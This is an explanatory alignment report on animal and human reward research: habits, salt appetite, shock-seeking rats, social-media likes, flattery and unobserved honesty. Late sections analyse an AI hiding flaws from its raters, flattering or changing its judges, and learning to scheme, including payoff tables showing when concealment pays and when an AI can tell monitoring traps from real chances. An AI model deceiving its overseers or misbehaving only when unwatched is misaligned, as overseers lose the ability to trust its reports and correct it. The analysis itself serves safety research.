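For a long time, the only evidence that overtraining produces habits in people was a 2009 experiment with 31 participants. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five failed attempts to show the same effect.

In one experiment, students pressed a left or right foot pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist on that side. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students so. Students cut their responses for that wrist by 74 percent and for the other by only 2 percent, whereas a student acting from habit should have kept pressing for the disconnected wrist. Longer training made no reliable difference.

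| What people worked for | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue |
| Coins in a computer game | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue |
| Snacks, first attempt | 64 | about 1,900 presses in one day | about 8,600 presses in three days |
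| Snacks, second attempt | 51 | about 2,100 presses in one day | about 11,400 presses in three days |

The noise experiment came closest to showing a habit. People with 48 trials differed slightly from people with 4, but people with 96 did not, so the difference was probably chance. The snack experiments copied the 2009 study closely. Participants earned two snacks, ate one of them until they wanted no more, and then pressed less for that one, whether they had trained for one day or three. The results were nearly four times as probable if longer training had no effect on this drop as if it had one. In the second attempt, people who had trained longer were more likely to report pressing without having to remember to, so their pressing may have become more automatic, though they could still stop.

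Some patients with compulsive disorders keep responding for a reward after it has been devalued. De Wit and colleagues' failed attempts to induce habits experimentally suggest that these patients have trouble planning rather than unusually strong habits. A machine could show the same symptom if its planner were weak or short of time.

Later attempts have had mixed results. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) used a phone app that people played in daily life, and longer training did produce habits, though the most engaged players tended to stay flexible. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports inflexible responding after about an hour, but only after excluding between 30 and 50 percent of participants. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues,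 2025) used a test in which responding prevents the reward, and detected no habits. People plainly have habits outside the laboratory, where they may have practiced for years. But a result this hard to reproduce in people is weak grounds for predicting that a more capable planner would get stuck in its routines.

### A sudden attraction to salt

Overtrained rats are slow to respond when the value of something changes. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) showed that rats can also respond to a change in value before they have experienced it.

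The experiment used 12 rats, each with a small tube that delivered liquid straight into its mouth. When a metal lever slid out of one wall with a particular sound, the rat got a squirt of water three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall signaled sugar water, and a third lever signaled that no liquid would come. The rats came to nibble the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

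After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency, a condition laboratory rats almost never experience. The next day, they presented the salt lever without salt. The rats approached it on its first appearance and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although pushing it had never delivered anything. Their behavior toward the other two levers did not change. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever, again before they had retasted the strong solution.

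The learning rule from earlier in this report can't explain why the rats approach the salt lever. By the end of training, the lever has a negative value, say −2. That value changes only after a prediction error, and the rats have received no salt since their bodies changed, so the rule predicts that they will keep away. A planner that looks up remembered outcomes would also keep away. It would correctly predict salt, but it would remember salt that strong only as disgusting.

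*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) proposes adjusting the stored value at the moment the animal meets the cue. Leaving out later rewards, the version that Robinson and Berridge apply to salt is

attraction = learned value + log κ

where κ (kappa) represents the current state of the body and brain. In the normal state κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the lever's attraction stays at −2. If sodium deficiency raises κ to 55, whose natural logarithm is about 4, the attraction becomes +2. The formula has to add because multiplying −2 by any positive number would leave it negative.

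But the increase in κ must apply only to cues for salt. If κ rose for every cue, the value of the lever that predicted nothing would go from 0 to 4, and the rats ignored that lever throughout. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rat's brain keeps a record of what the lever predicts, separate from how good or bad it has been.

Byrnes's design from the earlier candy example has this feature, because a simple built-in formula weights learned forecasts of taste according to what the body needs. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* applies it to salt. Suppose sugar always has a weight of 2, while salt normally has a weight of −2, which rises to 2 when the body lacks sodium.

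| Lever | Forecast | Value normally | Value when short of sodium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | salt 1, sugar 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Sugar | salt 0, sugar 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | salt 0, sugar 0 | 0 | 0 |

This reproduces the rats' behavior without any new learning. Evolution had to supply the weights, which makes sense for salt because wild animals often run short of it. A learner could instead learn by trial and error that salt is good in one state and bad in another, but this would take longer, and a sick animal might not have the time.

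The experiment doesn't show that rats can use the new value in every kind of decision. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier studies in which sodium-deprived rats did not choose actions that would get them salt until they had tasted it while deprived. In other studies, though, deprivation alone made rats press a lever associated with salt more often. The instant change may depend on a distinctive cue that can itself become attractive. If so, the effect is less general than in Byrnes's design, which would apply the new weights to any plan the learner thought of.

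The reward signal also depends on the body's state. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that a salty solution normally lowered the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its resting level. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks than sugar did. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) builds a similar dependence into a standard reinforcement learning agent by adding a drive function, which measures how far the simulated body is from its ideal state.

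### Returning to a rod that gives shocks

The sodium-deprived rats approached the salt lever, and they did enjoy the salt when it came. They licked their lips and paws, as rats do for sugar, and gaped in disgust less than half as often as before. Psychologists use such reactions to measure "liking", the pleasure an animal gets from something. "Wanting" is the pull that makes an animal pursue it. Berridge and Robinson, in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (2016), argue that addiction makes people want a drug more and more without liking it any more.

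In *Wanting what hurts*, rats kept touching an electrified rod while a laser stimulated their amygdala, which shows how strongly an animal can want something it doesn't like. The rod took up only about 2 percent of the chamber floor, and the laser switched on whenever a rat came within 2 centimeters of it. Over three daily sessions of up to 20 minutes, rats with light-sensitive cells took about 14 shocks a session, compared with 1.75 for control rats. The true difference may be larger, because the researchers removed any rat that reached 20 shocks. On the first day, the control rats spent about two minutes kicking bedding at the rod, a defensive response to threats, and afterward they mostly stayed away.

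The attraction was more than a reflex set off by being close to the rod. When a barrier the size of a shoebox stood in the way, the stimulated rats climbed over it and touched the rod 10 to 12 times a session, compared with about once for control rats. The stimulated rats also worked to hear a sound they had previously heard near the rod.

The rats do not seem to have accepted the shocks just to get the laser. A rat could have had the laser without a shock by sitting close to the rod without touching it, but none did. About 40 percent of the rats would not work for the laser when it came alone, yet they received nearly as many shocks as the others.

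*Wanting what hurts* goes further and argues that the shocks contributed to the attraction, because stimulated rats touched a harmless dummy rod no more than control rats did, even when touching it switched on the laser. This evidence is weaker because the study had only four control rats and all the groups touched the dummy often, about 18 to 26 times, so extra attraction would have been hard to detect.

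The shocks probably still hurt. The rats often flinched, and their quick retreat once the laser stayed off suggests they already knew the rod was unpleasant. Suppose a rat had correctly learned that the rod was worth −5, and the laser added 10 to the rod's pull. The net pull would be +5 with the laser on, so the rat would approach, and −5 with it off, so the rat would retreat. More shocks would not stop the rat from approaching while the laser was on, because they would only confirm an estimate that was already right. *Wanting what hurts* also cautions that the rats may have wanted the rod without wanting the shocks.

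In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) paired laser stimulation of the central amygdala with sugar for some rats and with cocaine for others. Each group came to pursue only the reward paired with the laser. The cocaine result is more striking because most rats prefer sweet water to cocaine when given the choice. But in a standard fear-learning experiment, where rats could not choose whether to encounter the threat, the same stimulation made them more defensive. The laser seems to strengthen a motivation whose direction depends partly on the situation.

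### Raccoons and pigs that kept their coins

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, trained animals for shows and advertisements. Their 1961 article described animals that learned a trick for food and then slowly stopped doing it properly. A raccoon learned to pick up a coin and drop it into a box. When it had to deposit two coins, it held on to them and rubbed them together, sometimes for minutes, as raccoons do with food. A pig learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, but after some weeks it began dropping them on the way, pushing them along the ground with its snout and tossing them in the air. Eventually it took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer earned enough food for the day, and making it hungrier made the problem worse.

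The Brelands called this instinctive drift. More practice made both the pig and the overtrained rats behave less sensibly, but in opposite ways. The rats kept doing what they had learned after it stopped being worthwhile, whereas the pig replaced a learned act that was still rewarded with one that no trainer had rewarded.

Dayan and Berridge link the pig's behavior to how a cue can take on some properties of the reward it predicts. The coin came to predict food, so the pig treated it partly as food. Pigeons likewise peck a lit key differently depending on whether it predicts food or water. But the animal does not simply mistake the cue for the reward. When a hungry rat learns that another rat's arrival predicts food, it greets and grooms the other rat rather than trying to eat it.

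Another possibility is that pigs find rooting rewarding in itself. The pig would then have been choosing between two rewards and undervaluing the food. A built-in response and a built-in reward could produce the same behavior, and the Brelands' descriptions aren't enough to distinguish them. The Brelands trained thousands of animals and were writing about the failures, so their stories don't show how often trained behavior decays this way.

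### What a machine would share

A brain-like AGI would share some of the overtrained rats' slowness, because it could not look up what its reward function would now give. If its programmers rewrote the reward function overnight, the AGI would still have its old values the next morning. Similarly, rats that plan usually have to taste a food in its new condition before they change how hard they work for it.

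A brain-like AGI need not have a separate habit system, and that system's failures would probably be less dangerous than a planner's. The overtrained rat presses a lever but has no interest in the pellets, so it would not look for another way to get them. A planner that had learned the wrong goal would look for other ways to reach it, and artificial agents have shown this kind of goal misgeneralization, as a later section describes. A brain gets no notice that a reward has changed, but engineers would know when they had changed one and could delete the stored routines that depended on it.

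An AGI would not need sodium, but its designers might let its battery level, budget or deadlines change the weight it gives to different outcomes. Byrnes would like them to do so deliberately. He compares an AGI to a car, whose wheels must turn as soon as the driver turns the steering wheel, and wants supervisors to be able to change its motivations just as fast, even while it is carrying out plans they don't understand. The salt experiment is encouraging evidence that a learned world model and a short built-in formula can work together in this way. It also shows a risk in testing, because an observer who watched the rats avoid the lever for fifty trials would have had no hint that they would soon rush toward it. Designers who wrote the weights themselves could at least list the states in which to test the AGI.

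Nothing in the textbook learner corresponds to the laser in the shock-rod experiment, because its value estimates determine what it does. But engineers sometimes add other terms to those estimates, such as a bonus for trying new things. If a fault kept that bonus from wearing off for one object, the learner could keep returning to something it correctly rated as harmful. An engineer would have to inspect the total that drives the learner's choices, since the value estimates alone would not reveal the problem.

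The implications of the Brelands' pig for a machine depend on why the pig rooted. If rooting was a built-in response to anything that predicts food, a machine without such responses would not behave the same way. If rooting was itself rewarding, a machine that programmers give small rewards for useful intermediate steps might likewise keep repeating those steps and neglect the task.

Most of these animals had little else to do. Adams's rats had a lever that gave them nothing, and the rats with the shock rod were in an otherwise dull chamber. People also behave oddly when they have little to do. *Wanting what hurts* mentions an experiment in which volunteers who had said they would pay to avoid a shock spent 15 minutes alone with a button that delivered one. Several pressed it, one of them 190 times. A working AI would rarely have so few options. But Warlow and colleagues' rats could have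 had sugar and still pursued only cocaine, so when something amplifies one motivation this strongly, better options may not change the behavior.

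## Flattery and the pursuit of likes

The animals described so far got their rewards from a pump, a laser or a food dispenser. Approval comes from another person, who may be mistaken about what they are approving and whose standards may change. Approval is also the human reward most like the ratings developers use to train AI systems.

### Praise and money in the brain

Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008), in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, scanned the brains of 19 people as they won money or learned that others thought well of them. Both rewards activated the striatum, in overlapping areas. Their institute's press release, *Praise = money?* (NIPS, 2008), connects this to a theory that people are nice to others for approval just as they work for a salary.

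The scans did not test flattery, since participants did not have to be nice to anyone while being scanned. Activity in the striatum also doesn't show what a person finds rewarding about a situation. *The role of the striatum in social behavior*, a review, notes that this activity rises when people give to charity or watch someone else succeed. It did not rise in people diagnosed with autism when they gained a good reputation, so the response to approval may vary considerably between people.

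Each point in a brain scan averages the activity of many neurons, so praise and money could activate different neurons within the same point. *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* reanalyzed the 2008 data to compare finer patterns of activity. In parts of the striatum, the patterns for praise and money were similar, which makes separate groups of neurons less likely. Some other brain regions respond differently to social and nonsocial rewards. When 40 adults looked at social and nonsocial images matched for how pleasant and exciting they were, the amygdala and two other regions responded more to the social ones (*Differential neural and behavioural responses to social vs nonsocial rewards in adults*).

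Even a perfect match would not show that evolution made approval an innate reward. The striatum also responds to money, which is certainly not an evolved reward. People learn to value money because of what it brings. A child might learn to value praise in the same way, because praise tends to come before food, help and company. The question matters less for an engineer, who can make approval a reward by writing it into the reward function.

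### When people post again

Researchers can measure approval on social media by counting likes. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) treated posting a picture as a lever press and likes as food pellets. Their model, which comes from research on how fast animals work for rewards, predicts when people will post but not what they will post.

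The learner in the model weighs two costs. Posting again quickly takes effort, while waiting means missing the likes that another post would have earned. A simple version of the idea is

cost of waiting t hours = effort ÷ t + (average likes per hour × t)

which is lowest when t is the square root of effort divided by average likes per hour. If the effort is 64 and likes have been arriving at 1 an hour, the best wait is 8 hours. If they arrive at 4 an hour, it falls to 4 hours. The learner doesn't know the average in advance and has to keep correcting its estimate with prediction errors. People should therefore post sooner after a period in which likes have come in quickly.

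Lindström and colleagues tested this on over a million posts by 4,168 people, about half of them on Instagram and the rest on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. On Instagram, people waited about 18 percent (8 hours) less before posting again when their estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, the wait was 8, 16 and 18 percent shorter. The model described about 70 percent of Instagram users better than one in which each person posts at a steady average rate. That is a weak baseline, but the model also did better than several others, including one based on how animals forage.

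A person on holiday may take better pictures and also post more often, so these records can't show that likes cause posting. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. The likes supposedly came from other participants, but the researchers set the numbers. Each post got 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11 percent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes. The experiment shows that likes can affect how often people post, at least for a few minutes in a setting with little else to do.

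The effect varied widely among users. When Lindström and colleagues sorted them into four groups by how they learned, one group hardly responded to likes. People with many followers also seemed to find each like less rewarding.

### What likes teach people to say

An AI would be more worrying if approval changed what it said than if approval only made it work faster. In 2021, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, looked for this effect in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court and half about a passenger whom United Airlines had dragged off a plane. A program trained on 26,000 hand-labeled tweets identified which of the 12.7 million expressed moral outrage.

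If someone's outraged tweets got twice the usual likes and shares one day, they expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next. For someone who posts four outraged tweets a day, that is about one extra in ten days. Brady and colleagues point out that small effects can add up on a large network, but they did not measure how much this one does. The effect was smaller in people who had been tweeting for longer, as one would expect if they had already learned most of what they could from likes.

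The details look like reinforcement learning. More feedback than in the previous week predicted more outrage in both groups. Less feedback than usual predicted less outrage only in the group that had tweeted about Kavanaugh. Brady and colleagues suggest that people notice likes more than missing likes. An engineered learner would probably not share this asymmetry, because a program can read a reward of 0 as easily as a reward of 10. Feedback also seems to have reinforced outrage more than negativity in general, since feedback on negative tweets had a weaker effect in one group and none in the other.

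Two experiments, each with 120 people, tested whether likes cause people to post more outrage. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from a new network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. When outrage earned more likes, they chose it more and more. The researchers had told them to earn as many likes as they could, so the experiments show that people can learn what an audience rewards, but not how much they care about likes without that instruction.

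People who had just seen a feed of mostly outraged posts tended to choose outrage on their first turn, before they had received any likes. This may be the part of the study most relevant to brain-like AGI. A learner without a world model has to discover by trial and error which statements please people, but one with a good world model could infer this from what its audience already likes, and so could flatter a stranger at the first attempt.

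Brady and colleagues measured only what people wrote, so their results don't show that the users felt any angrier. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked people how outraged they had been when they wrote their tweets, and found that readers consistently overestimated their outrage. If likes reward the appearance of a feeling, readers may misjudge how strong the feeling is. People who judged an AI's goals by its agreeable answers could make the same mistake.

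### What flattery does to the flattered

Flattery is praise that someone gives to be liked and to gain by it. Gordon's *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (1996) pooled the research on flattery and similar tactics. These tactics slightly improved people's ratings of the flatterer's performance and had a clearly larger effect on how much they liked the flatterer. The results varied with the tactic, how transparent it was, and whether the person judging was its target or only a witness.

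A supervisor's liking for an employee can later lead to better performance ratings. In *Effects of Impression Management on Performance Ratings*, Wayne and Liden (1995) asked about employees' efforts to make a good impression when they had been working with a supervisor for six weeks. Those efforts indirectly predicted the supervisor's ratings at six months, through how much the supervisor liked the employee and felt similar to them. The researchers didn't assign employees to flatter or not, so some of the link may reflect other differences between them.

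Recognizing flattery gives only partial protection. In a 2010 experiment by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, 55 students read a leaflet in which a fictional department store blatantly flattered them. According to HKUST, the researchers' university in Hong Kong, they measured the students' instant reactions to the store and their considered opinions, then asked about the store again three days later. The students could correct their considered opinions for the store's obvious motive, but an instant liking remained. This liking had more influence than the considered opinion, according to the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*. Students who did a self-affirmation exercise before reading the leaflet were unmoved by the flattery, according to HKUST (2010), perhaps because they had less need of it.

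Flattery can lead to more serious mistakes than liking a shop too much. Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) studied chief executives of American companies. Those who received more flattery and agreement thought more highly of their own strategic judgment. They were also less likely to change strategy when their companies did badly, and the companies were more likely to go on doing badly. The causation could partly run the other way, because a chief executive who is sure of himself may attract flatterers and drive out critics. In either case, the flattered chief executives heard less criticism of failing strategies.

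### Pleasing the judge and spoiling the judge

The Twitter users and the chief executives went wrong in different ways. The users learned to say what pleased their audience, which can happen without the audience's judgment getting worse. The chief executives' own judgment got worse, which can happen even if the people around them learn nothing.

Flattery and the pursuit of likes matter for AI because some designers want human approval to guide it. In a 2025 book chapter on AI that learns from experience, Silver and Sutton list likes among the signals that could serve as reward. They also propose a reward function based on measurements such as heart rate or exam results and adjusted according to how satisfied users say they are. Silver has argued that an AI whose goal was human well-being would change course as soon as its actions began to distress people.

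An AI that learned to say what pleases people would be an example of specification gaming, because its designers wanted good work but rewarded work that looked good. The AI need not intend to deceive. If reassuring reports get more approval than accurate ones, it will learn to give reassuring reports.

If the AI also made its judges worse, its designers would lose their means of noticing problems. Silver's plan relies on people becoming unhappy when things go wrong, but the chief executives studied by Park and colleagues kept to their strategies even then. The two failures also make each other worse. Suppose an AI gets a reward of 1 for approval and has to report on work that contains a flaw. If it admits the flaw, the judge approves half the time, so its average reward is 0.5. If it hides the flaw, the judge approves unless he notices it.

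| Chance that the judge notices | Average reward for hiding the flaw | Penalty that would make hiding no better than honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | none needed |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 4 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 49 |

If a judge notices 60 percent of hidden flaws, the AI does better by being honest. If months of pleasant reports make him complacent and he notices only 40 percent, hiding flaws becomes the better policy, even though nobody has changed the reward function. A penalty for suspected hiding can make honesty the better policy again, but it has to grow quickly as the judge gets worse, and he will sometimes impose it on honest reports. If he catches 1 percent of hidden flaws and wrongly accuses 2 percent of honest reports, no penalty works, because honest reports are penalized more often than those that hide flaws.

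### How far the human evidence applies

In the studies of likes, people find approval rewarding, or have learned to value it, and ordinary value learning then shapes what they do to get it. Any brain-like AGI would have the value learning but not necessarily the reward for approval, so the human evidence is a warning only about designs that have both.

The way people respond to being flattered should carry over almost completely, since the judge of an AI would still be a person. No assumption about brain-like learning is needed here. The studies of flattery apply to whoever rates the AI's work, whatever is inside the machine. (A later section covers flattery by language models.)

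Social media users can put the phone down, so these records are better evidence of how common the behavior is than experiments on an animal alone with a lever. The typical effects were modest. But the samples leave out people who tried social media and lost interest. Users also have jobs, friends and convictions that compete with likes. An AI rewarded only by approval would have no such competing interests and could respond much more strongly.

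People may also want something that approval ratings don't capture. Someone who wants to be admired may take little pleasure in applause they had to force, which matters for the Approval Reward hypothesis in the next section. A behavior-only reward that counts likes would be the same whether a like was forced or sincere.

### When the learner outclasses its judge

Human flatterers have to worry about onlookers. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, point out that the target of flattery enjoys it and wants to believe it, while a bystander doesn't enjoy it and looks for the motive. In 13 studies with 4,612 participants, they found that people who saw a leader reward a flatterer often thought the leader naive and less competent, and the organization less fair. Chan and Sengupta, in *Observing flattery*, report that even when a compliment seems sincere, witnesses may approve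 of it on reflection but still feel an immediate, envious dislike of the person who gave it.

These consequences restrain human flatterers only if someone else is watching. When an AI talks to each user privately and tells each one something different, no one else sees the flattery unless the AI's developers arrange for it. The AI could also learn the tastes of millions of people who judge it, whereas an ambitious employee learns those of one boss.

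The greater change is in ability. A boss can usually check some of what an employee says because the two know roughly the same things. If an AI understood the work far better than its judge, it could predict which flaws the judge would miss and leave only those in. In the table, this moves the AI toward the bottom row even if the judge gets no worse. A gifted human fraud can do the same for a while, but other experts eventually examine the work. If an AI were capable enough, there might be no human experts able to check its work.

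Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, goes further and argues that if human feedback is part of the reward, a capable AI could get more reward by forcing people to give positive feedback or by changing the people. Flattery is the mild version of this. He also argues that letting user satisfaction adjust a mixture of other signals, such as profits and health measurements, doesn't help if every available mixture leads a capable AI to dangerous behavior. He calls this set of choices a "100-dimensional snake pit". His argument assumes an AI that can plan around its makers' attempts to correct it. He agrees that with weaker systems, engineers can watch for bad behavior, change the reward and train again.

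Engineers have some defenses that a flattered boss lacks. They can ask several copies of an AI the same question, tell each copy something different about the user's opinion, and check whether the answers change to match. They can delay the reward until the results of the work are in, though this slows learning. They can also have the work rated by people who have never dealt with the AI, since people who witness flattery tend to be less charmed by it than its targets. These new raters would be a good remedy for complacency, but they would also miss any flaw that no person can see.

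## People who behave well when nobody is watching

The people in the studies of likes and flattery had an audience. In experiments where nobody can find out who cheated, some people cheat as much as they can, but others cheat only a little and many don't cheat at all. For decades, economists assumed that people would cheat in this situation if lying paid. We would expect the same if approval rewarded people only for being seen to behave well.

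### Rolling a die in private

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, had students in Zurich roll a die in private and report the first number. Reporting a 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, and a 6 paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and invited the students to keep rolling to check that the die was fair, so the number showing at the end revealed nothing about the first roll. Nobody could identify an individual liar, but honest students would report each number about a sixth of the time, so the totals show how much lying went on.

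| Payoff reported, in francs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 389 students | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Share if everyone were honest | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Presumably nobody lied to get nothing, so the 6.4 percent who reported a payoff of 0 were honest people who had rolled a 6. Honest people roll a 6 one time in six, which suggests that about 39 percent of the students (6 × 6.4) were honest. By a similar calculation, at most 22 percent would have claimed 5 francs whatever they rolled. Others lied without claiming the maximum, since far more than a sixth of the students reported 4.

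A student who claimed 4 francs may have wanted to look honest to the experimenters, who could see each report but not the roll. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi therefore ran a version in which students took their winnings from an envelope of coins, sealed the rest inside, and dropped the envelope into a box at the door. Nobody could tell who had taken what, yet these 137 students took about as much as 140 others whose envelopes the experimenters could trace. In another version, 34 students chose their payoff without rolling a die, and 15 percent still took less than 5 francs. Some of the restraint in the main experiment may therefore have been reluctance to be greedy.

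*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies of this kind, covering more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a typical experiment with a top payoff of $1, people would have averaged 50 cents if everyone had been honest, and they actually averaged 62 cents. Raising the potential gain to as much as $50 made almost no difference.

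Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with over 1,600 people to find out why. In one, people drew from an urn and reported whether they had drawn the high payoff or the low one. Suppose 100 people draw, and a fifth of those with a low draw lie about it. If only 10 people really drew the high payoff, 18 of the 28 who report it are lying. If 60 really drew it, only 8 of 68 are lying, so reporting it looks much less suspicious. When Abeler and colleagues raised the share of high draws from 10 to 60 percent, the share of people who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points. People who disliked only the act of lying would not have responded to this change.

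People also lied less when a computer made the draw and the researchers could check it, so reputation evidently matters. It can't be the whole explanation, because people who cared only about looking honest would often all give the same report, and that did not happen in any of the 90 studies. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

### Lost wallets

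In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues tested honesty outside the laboratory. They handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at public and private institutions in 355 cities across 40 countries, then recorded whether the recipients contacted the owners. According to Silicon Canals, recipients contacted the owners of 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with a modest amount. Scientific American reports that wallets with money had the higher rate in 38 of the 40 countries. Neither the public nor professional economists had predicted this.

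Cohn and colleagues think that people care about the owner and also don't want to see themselves as thieves. Ignoring an empty wallet may feel like laziness, but keeping one with cash in it feels like stealing. Concern for the owner matters too, since recipients were more likely to report a wallet if it contained a key, which was useless to them (*Humans are surprisingly honest when it comes to returning lost wallets*, from PBS).

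These recipients were not entirely unobserved. Ethics Unwrapped's *Lost Wallet Found Honesty* points out that a stranger had given them the wallet instead of keeping it, which may have encouraged them to be honest too. This could explain why so many people reported wallets, but not why they were more likely to report those with money, since a stranger also handed over the wallets without money. The die experiments are better evidence about behavior in private, while the wallets show that people are reluctant to cheat outside games too.

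### Choosing not to know

People behave less well when they can avoid finding out whether they are hurting someone. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang had people choose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. One option paid the chooser $6 and the other paid $5. The $6 option might leave the stranger with $1 instead of $5, or it might be better for both of them. Choosers could find out which was true by clicking a button, at no cost.

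Someone who cared about the stranger would click to see the stranger's payoffs. Many people did not, and they chose the generous option less often than people who were shown those payoffs from the start. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in an experiment where even the researchers could not tell who had chosen what. *First Show Me the Money* used another version of the game, in which people saw their own payoffs before deciding whether to look at the stranger's, and 58 percent chose the more selfish option.

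Even the generosity that remains may not come from concern for the stranger. *Face saving or fair minded* (2013) notes that an anonymous giver may still mind that the recipient will think badly of whoever made the choice. People were also less generous when Kuang and colleagues hid the chooser's responsibility from the stranger. In a game of this kind, a computer picks at random if the chooser is too slow, so the stranger can't tell whether a person or the computer made the selfish choice.

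In the die experiment, people resist telling a lie that nobody could detect, but in the button experiment, they readily avoid learning a fact that would make them feel obliged to be generous. These results are easier to reconcile if people hold back to avoid thinking badly of themselves. A student who rolls a 2 and types 5 can hardly avoid thinking of it as a lie, whereas someone who never clicks the button doesn't have to think about hurting anyone.

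### Byrnes's hypothesis

Byrnes proposes that the human reward function responds to thoughts of this kind. He calls this reward Approval Reward and explains it in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. He starts with a case in which you are talking to Zoe, whom you like, and you are paying attention to each other. If she seems pleased, a built-in circuit in your brain generates reward, and if she seems displeased, it generates negative reward. The effect is stronger if you admire Zoe and weaker if you consider her unimportant.

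The circuit has no direct access to Zoe's feelings, so it relies on what the brain has learned about other people. Predictors like those in the earlier candy example learn which situations go with Zoe being pleased or displeased, and they also respond when you only imagine her. Byrnes thinks the imagined version produces a real but fainter reward, and we call the pleasant version pride. People can get it at any moment by thinking of how they would look to someone they admire, and he suspects they do so thousands of times a day, often without noticing.

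On this account, the student who has rolled a 2 considers typing 5 and briefly sees himself as a friend would see him. The thought feels bad, so he drops it, even if he doesn't believe the friend will ever find out. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, which would make most people anxious even if they knew the spider couldn't get out.

The reward can also respond to motives. If your friends would admire you for wanting to study, it feels good to think of yourself as someone who wants to study, even while you would rather eat candy. Byrnes thinks this is why people have desires they approve of and urges they disown. He also thinks it helps people carry out long plans, because someone saving for a car can feel proud of saving before they can buy it.

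Approval Reward doesn't guarantee kindness, because it makes people follow the norms of the people they admire. Byrnes notes that a 13-year-old will copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. Someone who admires ruthless people could feel proud of being ruthless.

### Why a behavior-only reward teaches concealment

A behavior-only reward depends on actions and their results, so it can penalize only the lies that someone or something detects. Suppose a lie adds 4 to a learner's reward and getting caught subtracts 20. For a learner with Approval Reward, the thought of how the lie would look also subtracts 5, whether or not anyone catches the lie.

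| Chance of getting caught | Average result of lying, behavior-only reward | Average result of lying, with Approval Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −6 | −11 |
| 10% | 2 | −3 |
| 0% | 4 | −1 |

The behavior-only learner can be expected to lie once lying is safe enough. The other learner stays honest even when lying is completely safe, but only because the gain is small. If the lie brought 6, this learner would lie too, because it would still come out ahead after subtracting the 5.

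Byrnes (2025), in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that a brain-like AGI with any behavior-only reward would eventually learn to pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to misbehave. Training can't catch every violation, so some violations are rewarded. Training therefore rewards always following the rules less consistently than following them except when the learner can get away with breaking them. He expects the learner to adopt the second policy over time.

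Nearly all reward functions so far are behavior-only, and Byrnes counts those for language models among them. Developers of these models often use a reward model, a second network trained on examples of good and bad answers, but it receives only the text that the language model produces. The main exception Byrnes mentions is a curiosity bonus, which depends on what the agent has already learned, and he thinks it makes alignment harder.

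Developers could try to remedy this with traps, in which the AI seems to have a safe chance to misbehave but is being watched. Byrnes thinks traps are a useful check but won't change what the AI wants. A prisoner caught trying to escape several times will still leave if a riot empties the prison and the gate is open. His failed attempts taught him which escapes are likely to fail, but he still wants to get out. Byrnes makes the same point with the example of someone who buys a bad scone and still likes good ones.

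This argument depends on whether the AI can tell a trap from a real opportunity. Suppose misbehavior brings a reward of 1 when nobody is watching and −10 when someone is, and the makers watch a fifth of the time. If the AI can't tell when they are watching, misbehaving brings 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 on average, so it learns to behave. If it can tell, it can misbehave only when unwatched and get 1 each time. Byrnes expects very capable AIs to be able to tell. Traps could keep a weaker system behaving well for a long time, though it might start misbehaving as it became more capable.

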